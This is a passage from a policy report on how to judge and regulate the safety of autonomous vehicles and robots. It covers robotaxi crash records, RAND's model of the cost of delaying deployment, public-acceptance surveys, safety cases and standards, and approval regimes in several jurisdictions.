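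Waymo answered one of the Austin reports by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that a good average does not justify continuing to expose children to a danger the company knows about. The objection is persuasive. The average is relevant to whether the service prevents injuries overall, and suspending it everywhere could put more human drivers on the road. But the district had asked only for a pause on school-day mornings and afternoons, which would have kept most of the benefit and removed most of this particular risk.

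### Avride

NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 into the software of Avride, a smaller company that was testing robotaxis in Texas with safety monitors still in the driver's seat. The agency had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of them with a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA thought this behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", according to The Machine Record.

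Avride replied that incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. On 20 August, it recalled the software in 223 vehicles because the software could make them change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride was due to update all of them by the end of the month.

Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether 16 crashes is a high number. But the descriptions are useful because they show the same error happening repeatedly. The monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone might have crashed more often.

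### Other operators

The United States has no national rule that makes robotaxi companies report how far they drive. Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo publish very little or no mileage data, so the researchers could count those companies' crashes but not calculate their crash rates.

| Operator | Crash evidence | Mileage | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 reportable driverless crashes, 2021–2024 | 50 million miles in that period | 68% fewer |
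| Cruise | 41 reportable driverless crashes, 2021–2024 | Only a round figure | Rough estimate |
| Zoox | 10 reportable crashes, 2021–2024, none of them driverless | Not in the study | Not possible |
| Avride | 16 crashes in NHTSA's inquiry, all with a monitor | Not in the record | Not possible |
| Tesla Robotaxi | No comparable count | No comparable figure | Not possible |
| Baidu | Outside the American reporting system | No comparable figure | Not possible |

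Cruise had roughly eight reportable crashes per million miles, an estimate based on 41 crashes over a little more than 5 million miles. It had driven that distance by October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and it stopped driverless service. The same method gives 2.4 crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco and 1.6 for Waymo. Cruise's mileage is a round number from a different source, but the true figure would have to be about three times as high for its crash rate to match that of human drivers. If the estimate is even roughly right, two companies ran driverless taxis in the same city under the same regulators with very different results, so Waymo's record is not evidence that another company's cars are safe.

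Tesla's robotaxis are too new to have much of a crash record. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates there are 1,000 of these vehicles, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports of the problem, three from social media, and no crashes. The much larger body of data on Tesla's driver assistance can't substitute for a robotaxi record because a human driver is supposed to correct that system's mistakes.

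Baidu runs driverless taxis in Chinese cities, but no crash rate comparable to Waymo's seems to be public. A comparison would need the company's mileage and Chinese police data for the same streets.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require mileage reports by month and place, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. They also want one record per crash and an end to completely redacted descriptions. Three researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions for the study, a method the team considers unsustainable as fleets grow.

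### Evidence that arrives after the risk

Fleet records are the only evidence that directly measures how often driverless cars hurt people, but they can be collected only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does better, a fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and didn't reach that distance until 2024. If its cars had been twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about six serious crashes over that distance.

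Less severe crashes can give an earlier warning. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have three or four in its first million, and a dangerous fleet should be noticeable quickly. But injury crash rates are not enough on their own, because in the school bus cases the cars repeated a dangerous error for months without a crash that would have appeared in the rates.

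Some of the mileage has to be built up again for every new city, type of road and major software change. Waymo combines all its software versions in one record. Recent miles dominate that record because the fleet has grown so fast, but a fault introduced last month would still barely show. A company launching its first driverless cars has no such record, so whoever approves the launch has to rely on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

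## Models and surveys on when to deploy

Human drivers continue to kill people while driverless cars are being tested. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites NHTSA's estimate of 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day. If a regulator keeps a car that is safer than human drivers off the road for another year of tests, some people will die that year in crashes the car would have prevented.

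### The cost-of-delay argument

Written out in steps, the argument against long testing is:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people and will continue to do so.
2. An automated driving system exists that would kill fewer people per mile.
3. People would use it in place of human driving, and not simply travel more.
4. Further testing would not save enough lives later to make up for those lost in the meantime.
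5. A death counts the same whether a person or a machine was driving.

Anyone who accepts all five has to accept that delay leads to more deaths. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, emphasizes the point about equal deaths in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Slotkin argues that people demand flawless machines but accept deaths caused by human drivers as part of daily travel, and that this double standard causes deaths.

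The rest of the argument depends on facts, and the immediate stakes are smaller than the 100 deaths a day on American roads. A car 10% safer than human drivers would save about one life a day if it took over a tenth of American driving, and about four a year if it took over a thousandth. Either gain would disappear if each mile of human driving were replaced by 1.11 automated miles. The large numbers in this debate come from later decades, when the cars would be better and more common, so they depend on a model of how quickly the cars improve and spread.

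### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares three hypothetical policies for the United States. The policies would allow automated cars to be sold once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user chooses all the inputs, and the model doesn't predict any of them. They include how fast driving grows, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, when automated cars arrive and how far they spread. The other inputs are whether automated cars make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether companies can upgrade cars already sold.

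Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all the conditions Kalra and Groves tried, and over 30 years in all of them. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Buyers then trust the cars more, so the cars reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

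A much simpler calculation helps to show where the difference comes from. Suppose that human drivers would always cause 37,000 deaths a year, and that the cars' share of driving and their safety both rise in straight lines:

lives saved in a year = 37,000 × share of driving × reduction in deaths per mile

| Launch | Safety compared with human drivers | Time to reach 80% of driving | Lives saved by 2070 |
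|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 40 years | 780,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 30 years | 400,000 |
| 2020 | 50% more dangerous, rising to 90% safer by 2035 | 40 years | 760,000 |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 40 years | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 30 years | 800,000 |

The top two rows follow RAND's scenarios. Their totals are about 30% below RAND's, probably because this version leaves out growth in travel, but in both versions an early launch saves about 1.9 times as many lives as a later one.

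The dangerous car in the table would cause about 1,800 extra deaths in its first five years, yet launching it would still save far more lives by 2070 than waiting until 2040. This result is awkward for the argument because, in a model like this, the case for early launch depends on assuming that the car will improve and that the alternative is a 20-year wait, and hardly at all on whether the car is safer than a human driver when it goes on sale. Kalra and Groves do ask how to weigh small early risks against larger later gains. But the people killed early would mostly not be the people saved later, and few regulators would approve a car they knew to be worse than a human driver.

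The last two rows show that the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly people adopt the car. Waiting five years for a much safer car saves slightly more lives than launching immediately if people then adopt it faster, but over 100,000 fewer if they don't.

The 90% ceiling is also uncertain. RAND says that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) object that investigators often infer human error when they find no obvious fault in the car or road, and that automated cars may crash in new ways.

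Kalra's spouse ran Nuro, a self-driving vehicle start-up, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### Knowing that the car is safer

The model takes the car's safety as an input, which testing has to measure. RAND says there is no accepted way to do this before the cars are in wide use. By the formula in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock, a fleet would have to drive 51 billion miles to show that its death rate is 10% below that of human drivers. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 245 years, so nobody could apply a 10% rule for deaths before launch.

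A regulator also cannot assume that a car is safer than a person because it drives itself competently most of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track. The system had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Commercial robotaxis are presumably much better, but Cruise's cars also seem to have crashed considerably more often than human drivers in San Francisco.

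Supporters of early deployment reasonably reply that it can start small. A hundred cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would probably kill nobody in their first year even if they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, and their injury crashes would soon reveal the problem. In the simple calculation, however, each year of delay to the whole programme would add about 27,000 deaths by 2070, because the lost year comes at the end, when automated cars do most of the driving. This supports a small launch that grows as the evidence comes in, but not selling cars to everyone on the basis of a 10% improvement that nobody has been able to measure.

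### Early crashes and public reaction

Kalra accepts that a bad early crash could delay adoption by more than careful testing would. She told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold for deployment is probably between just better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the deaths in Tempe and Mountain View. Self-driving cars can also anger the public without crashing. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. Nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing.

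Suppose launching now might provoke a backlash that delays deployment until 2040, and three more years of testing would prevent that backlash. By the simple calculation, testing first saves more lives than launching now if the chance of the backlash is above about one in five.

The reply is that more testing might not prevent it, because a much safer fleet will still kill someone eventually. The reaction to the San Francisco dragging is also mildly reassuring, because the penalty fell mostly on Cruise, which had the crash and handled it badly. Cruise lost its permit, but Waymo kept expanding and was open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

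### Who bears the risk

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people killed on the road are in vehicles and 20 are on foot. If a car cuts deaths in vehicles by 25% and raises deaths on foot by 50%, total deaths fall to 60 + 30 = 90, so the car is 10% safer overall. It would pass RAND's most permissive policy even though it increases the risk to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in it.

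Waymo's record shows large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests that this hasn't happened with its cars. People outside cars may also have the most to gain from replacing human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

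Figures for all pedestrians can still hide a danger to a smaller group, such as the children getting off school buses in Austin. A regulator can require that a car be no worse for any large group, but for small groups there will be too few crashes to tell whether the car is worse.

### What has happened since 2017

Automated cars have spread much more slowly than in RAND's early-launch scenario, even allowing for a slow start. A steady rise to 80% of American driving over 40 years would have brought them to about 12% by 2026. Waymo accounts for well under 0.01%.

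Safety has improved faster than in RAND's model, at least at Waymo. The model assumed that cars would learn mainly by driving a lot, so society would have to accept mediocre cars to get good ones. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over a distance that Americans collectively drive in less than an hour. Those miles were themselves an early deployment on public roads, which is consistent with the model, but the deployment was small and didn't require selling millions of cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers.

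The same record strengthens the argument that holding back Waymo's cars today would lead to avoidable deaths. If the cars replaced a tenth of American driving and cut deaths on those miles by 80%, they would save about 2,900 lives a year, though they have not driven enough miles to show a reduction that large. If they cut deaths by 10%, they would save about 370.

The safety of human drivers also changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.19 in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, so a car 10% safer than the 2024 average would be less than 3% safer than the 2025 average.

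### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys can't say whether a car is safe, but they bear on how quickly people would adopt it.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China to rate how acceptable various levels of traffic risk were. Some rated the risks of human driving and others rated those of self-driving cars. The researchers then estimated the level of risk that a given share of each group would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of the Koreans accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only 0.22 from self-driving cars. People in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths and is close to RAND's 75%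 policy.

As a check, Liu and colleagues told 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. These participants found its risk about as acceptable as another group found the risk of an ordinary taxi, but they felt more fear. This fits the main result but doesn't show that a taxi must be at least five times as safe to be accepted, because neither group considered one that was two or three times as safe.

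Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans and found that only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people think highly of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a later experiment, the researchers told half of 1,925 people about this bias. Those people rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but what they demanded of self-driving cars did not clearly change.

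Some of this confidence may be justified. If nine drivers have one crash each in some period and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and the nine really are twice as safe as average. They would take on more risk by switching to a car that is only 10% safer than average. Such a car would save lives only if the worst drivers switched to it.

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey of 1,000 people in December 2024 that used a stricter comparison, a "competent and careful" driver. About 37% would use a self-driving car as safe as that driver, 57% one slightly safer and 75% one much safer. In a follow-up in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged. A modest safety gain may therefore win more support than the American figures suggest,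 at least when people are asked about the cars being on the roads and not about riding in one. The survey should be read with some caution because it came from a project to help bring self-driving cars to market.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes longer discussions with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most rejected the average driver as a standard. They talked more about anticipating hazards and being considerate than about casualty rates, and they trusted independent certification and real-world results more than anything from the manufacturers. The sample was not representative, but participants had time to question an expert and change their minds.

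### What stated preferences can show

The risks people say they would accept are a poor guide to the risks they take. South Korea's actual road death rate was 8.5 per 100,000 people, more than eight times the rate that half of Liu and colleagues' Korean respondents called acceptable for human driving. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. People in both countries travel by road anyway, because they need to get to work. A regulator that enforced these answers as limits would have to ban ordinary cars.

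Most respondents have also never ridden in a driverless car. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries about Level 3 cars, warns that its answers may reflect people's general attitudes to new technology. Riding in a driverless car may change their minds, but greater familiarity with the idea has not reassured drivers in the United States. Zhang and Steinbach of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that drivers there became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025.

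People also have concerns other than safety. KPBS (2026) reports on a study in which more than 62% of American adults said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. The researchers linked this reluctance to fears about jobs and inequality, which a lower crash rate would not address.

Surveys are most useful for estimating public resistance to self-driving cars. They suggest that people would be slow to adopt a car only 10% safer than a human driver, which weakens the case for launching at that point. They don't establish how much risk a company may impose on pedestrians, because most of them measure willingness to ride.

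### Does the argument apply to robots?

The argument against delaying deployment is strong for cars because driving is so dangerous, but many jobs that robots might take over are less dangerous. If a robot would halve the injuries in a job that hurts 40 of every 1,000 workers a year, each year of delay means 20 injuries per 1,000 workers that the robot would have prevented. In a job that hurts one in 1,000, the robot can prevent at most one injury per 1,000 workers a year, so it does more harm than good if it causes two.

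Robots that lift heavy castings or enter burning buildings may therefore be good candidates for early use. A robot that folds laundry at home saves people time, which has some value, but safety is not a reason to deploy it early, because it could injure children who are in little danger when people fold laundry by hand. The decision is harder for robots that help disabled people get out of bed, since delay deprives those people of some independence and leaves their carers exposed to back injuries.

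Even where the work is dangerous, a robot that works beside people should be compared with other equipment as well as with a person doing the job by hand. A hoist or a fenced robot may remove most of the danger without putting a fast, autonomous machine next to anyone. Employers can also let robots learn behind a fence or at low speed, whereas a self-driving car eventually has to drive among other people's cars.

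No model like RAND's seems to exist for robots, and the existing injury records couldn't support one because they don't include hours of use. Someone who wants to deploy a workplace robot early on these grounds would first need to count the injuries in that particular job.

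## Safety cases, standards and law

Simulation, track tests and fleet records each cover part of a car's safety, and someone has to decide whether together they justify a release. The usual way to organise that decision is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

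A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians". Evidence includes test results, crash records and proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. A million simulated runs without a collision support a claim about real streets only if the simulator behaves like a real street, so the safety case needs an argument that it does.

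### A short case for the crosswalk

Suppose a company wants to release a car that drives past crosswalks at up to 40 km/h on dry, lit streets. Its main claim is that the car hits someone in fewer than one in a million encounters with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and does no further harm after a collision. A short safety case might rest on six smaller claims.

| | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
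| A | The car starts braking within a second of the first sign that someone will cross | Track tests with dummies, recordings of real crossings | Dummies don't glance or hesitate |
| B | The brakes can then stop it in time | Stopping tests with a full load | Worn tyres |
| C | In simulation, it hits someone in 0.2 of every million encounters | Importance sampling, plus a search for likely failures | The search may miss a kind of failure |
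| D | The simulator is no easier than the street | The same scenarios in simulation and on a track | Few scenarios, all with dummies |
| E | Simulated pedestrians behave like real ones | Recordings from the streets where the car will drive | Rare behaviour, and reactions to a car with no driver |
| F | After any contact, the car stays still until someone has checked | Tests with a dummy lying against the bumper | Positions nobody thought of |

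A and B show that the car can handle an ordinary crossing. C gives the failure probability, but only if D and E are true. F is included because a test that ends at first contact would miss what Cruise's car did in San Francisco, where it hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over.

E is the weakest part of the argument. In the earlier example with a single disturbance, raising the standard deviation by a tenth made failures almost eight times as likely. If the crosswalk is equally sensitive, the same increase would raise the rate in C from 0.2 to about 1.6 in a million, and the main claim would be false.

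More work on the other claims can't make up for doubt about E. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each of the other five claims and 60% sure of E. The main claim needs all six, so the assessor can be at most 60% sure of the whole case, and possibly only 55%. Ten times as many simulator runs would strengthen C but barely raise confidence in the whole case. Filming more crossings, or making the car depend less on E, would help more. Slowing to 30 km/h near crosswalks, for example, shortens the braking distance by 44%.

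The safety case also can't justify its own target. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 meets pedestrians at 50 crosswalks a day, a target of one collision per million encounters allows the fleet to hit someone about once a week. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often human drivers hit people at the same crosswalks, and partly on a judgement that the engineers have no special authority to make.

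### Looking for confirmation

Developers write a safety case to show that a system is safe. Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people with this goal tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The best-documented example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards in the case unresolved, and an independent adviser had approved the work.

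The Nimrod safety case recorded the open hazards, and a careful reader could have found them. But recording hazards helps only if someone reads the case carefully, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not provide that scrutiny. Hiring an outside assessor is the most common remedy for a developer's bias, but it works only if the assessor has the expertise, the time and enough independence to refuse approval. An assessor whose next contract depends on the developer may lack that independence.

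Other remedies depend less on one person's integrity. A regulator can keep some test scenarios secret or run its own black-box search for failures. Developers can list the strongest doubts about each claim and answer them in the safety case.

Companies can also commit in advance to suspending service if their vehicles crash too often. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose a company promises to suspend its service if it has four or more injury crashes in its first million miles. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, this rule would stop a fleet with twice the human crash rate 94% of the time, and a fleet with Waymo's present record about 0.5% of the time. It would stop a fleet that matches the human rate only about half the time, so it is not a reliable test for fleets close to that rate.

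### The main standards

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the standard that deals most directly with safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting. It lists many hazards and topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements after release that could disprove a claim. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a particular road test.

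ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs because a system's design can't handle a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. Developers using ISO 21448 look for unknown dangerous situations, then reduce the danger of those they have found. Uber's and Cruise's systems worked as designed, so their failures fall under ISO 21448.

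ISO 34502 (2022) describes how to choose and run test scenarios. It groups disturbances by whether they affect what the car senses, what other traffic does or how the car itself moves. Under the standard, the car should avoid any reasonably foreseeable crash that a competent, careful driver could prevent. The standard covers motorways and similar roads, so it does not directly help with crosswalks. The models used to estimate what such a driver could prevent are also often crude. They brake hard or do nothing, whereas a careful person may slow down before an emergency.

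The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, has one part for the manufacturer and another for the installer. The second part requires the installer to assess the whole application, including the tool, the load and the people nearby, and it now includes the limits on contact force.

None of these standards is binding by itself. They matter when a law, a contract or a court refers to them.

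### The United States and the Cybercab

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards set by NHTSA, and the agency investigates if it has doubts. Carmakers don't need federal approval before they put a car on sale.

Most of these standards concern equipment and crash protection. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. The agency called it "an independent question" whether the software brakes when it should. A driverless car can therefore meet every federal standard without anyone outside the company having checked how it drives.

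NHTSA's September 2026 audit of Tesla's Cybercab examines the data behind Tesla's certification, particularly how far it relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the agency sent Tesla 21 requests on 10 September to answer under oath. In one, NHTSA asks how a car without a pedal satisfies the rule that a foot control must work the brakes. In another, it asks whether Tesla fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car, which could conflict with the ban on disabling required equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is one sentence stating that the whole file is confidential.

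Tesla could have applied for an exemption instead. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also builds vehicles without manual controls, and in September 2025 it applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. Covington explains that such exemptions are limited in number and duration, and that NHTSA generally has to find the vehicle at least as safe as one that complies. Zoox got its exemption in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the audit as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla" (quoted in Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

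The audit had produced no published finding by early December. Any finding will mostly concern pedals, mirrors and paperwork, so whether Tesla wins or loses, the outcome won't show how well the car drives. The dispute may also be temporary, since the agency is working on eight rule changes for vehicles like this one.

Rules on how automated vehicles drive are further off. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish defining "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. In June, the agency withdrew an earlier plan for a voluntary federal programme. Industry had indicated few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

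### California and Congress

In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test autonomous cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them publicly. To get a deployment permit, it has to describe where and when the cars will operate, summarise its tests and certify that it is satisfied the cars are safe. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge passengers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

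This is more than the federal government asks for, but the company still judges its own evidence. Cruise held its operating permits when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

The main proposal for cars in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. As introduced in February, it would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless the maker has written a safety case. The case would have to describe the hardware, the operating conditions, the hazard analysis and the criteria the maker used to accept the results. It would also have to explain how the car handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. The maker would show the case to the regulator on request, but would not need approval before selling the car.

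A safety case is hard to reconcile with American law, which requires federal vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms", as the law firm Sidley points out in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. An inspector can measure a stopping distance, but two competent inspectors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. The bill Sidley describes was still in committee in August 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup, and Congress didn't pass its two predecessors, from 2017 and 2021. A separate road-funding bill, which a House committee approved in May, would set federal safety requirements for automated lorries and require a human on board automated school buses.

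### Approval before release

Elsewhere, a government body usually has to approve the car first. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Place | What the company must show first | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | That the vehicle meets equipment and crash standards | The company | In force |
| California | Its tests, its operating conditions and its own certification of safety | Two state agencies | In force |
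| European Union | Freedom from unreasonable risk, and a system for managing safety | A national approval authority | In force since 2022 |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | An audited safety case | A national approval authority | Late January 2027 at the earliest |
| Great Britain | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | The transport secretary | Main scheme planned for late 2027 |
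| China | Safety of a particular model in a limited pilot | National ministries | Pilots under way |

The United Nations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, has nearly the same purpose but also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. The United States voted for it but has not written it into US law.

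Under the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object to Regulation 185, one of the new rules for driverless vehicles. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a start date about a month away, which was too early for this regulation. Until Regulation 185 takes effect, the main UN rule for cars that drive themselves is Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which has been in force since January 2021. Driver assistance is covered separately by *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

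Under the new rules, a maker must run a safety management system with regular audits, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, show that its simulator is credible, and report safety problems after release. The maker brings all of this together in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft from that spring contains no numerical performance thresholds. The draft's requirements are general, for instance that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

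The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver, which is stricter than the average driver, but nobody knows such a driver's crash rate. A proposed UN guidance text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each maker explain how it applies the standard and does not favour any method. One company could use a model driver that reacts in an emergency, as Waymo does, while another could set itself a harder test by choosing a model that also slows down beside parked vans. The carmakers' lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), is also concerned about the phrase and wants requirements that can be verified. Without an agreed method, approval authorities will have to decide case by case what meets the standard. In October, experts began workshops on how to apply the rules.

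The European Union has had a similar scheme since 2022. The maker must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks over its lifetime, and the approval authority can run its own tests to check this. Approval lets the company sell the vehicle, but national and local traffic law still determines where it may drive.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and makes a company answerable for how each car drives. A person who hands over control to such a car is generally immune from prosecution for its driving. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, which addresses the kind of conduct seen when Cruise briefed officials. The government planned to start the main scheme in the second half of 2027, with permits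 for pilot taxi and bus services before that.

China belongs to the same UN forum. Its representative said in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Meanwhile, China approves cars through pilot programs. In December 2025, its industry ministry cleared two Level 3 models for specific roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

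### Robots

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force, and it allows the makers of most robots to assess their own products.

The new regulation still lets manufacturers assess much machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess a safety function before sale if it has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The software must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and record data about its safety decisions.

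A robot arm might use a camera and a neural network to stop when a person comes close. The network then performs a safety function, so if it counts as self-evolving, the maker needs the independent assessment. If the network only plans the arm's path and an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm, that requirement doesn't apply. Makers therefore have a reason to keep learned software out of the safety function, as in the nuclear inspection robot, which uses a formally verified safety agent. This incentive is good for arms but less useful for a humanoid whose learned controller keeps it upright, because the same software moves the robot and prevents it from falling on someone.

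The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. It is open to argument whether a network that stops learning before sale also qualifies, although it can misjudge an unfamiliar scene just as badly.

The United States has no equivalent approval. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules about guards and lockout, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, though an inspector can cite it as evidence that a hazard was recognised. For household robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts after sale, through hazard reports and recalls.

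### Approval first or recall afterwards

The best evidence for requiring approval before release is that simple track tests with dummies could have exposed the faults in Uber's and Cruise's software. An approval authority could have required those tests.

Regulators who act afterwards also depend on information that arrives late. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In July 2026, NHTSA was still gathering data for an inquiry it had opened in 2024 into whether Full Self-Driving fails to warn drivers in time when visibility is poor (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), and the cars had stayed on the road in the meantime. A recall also may not fix the problem. In the school bus case, NHTSA was asking a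 year after its first inquiry whether the recall remedy had worked.

Supporters of the American approach can point to Waymo, which has the best published safety record of any driverless fleet and achieved it without needing federal approval. No authority could have confirmed that record beforehand, because the evidence comes from driving on public roads. Approval would also have delayed the safety benefit, and the UN rules took about ten years to write. Software can also be changed quickly. After Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed, the company recalled thousands of them and suspended its freeway service, Claims Journal reports.

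Waymo is an imperfect example because it needed permits in California. But its results are also good in Phoenix, where the state requires much less, and Cruise did badly despite holding California permits. Which company ran the cars seems to have mattered more than the permits.

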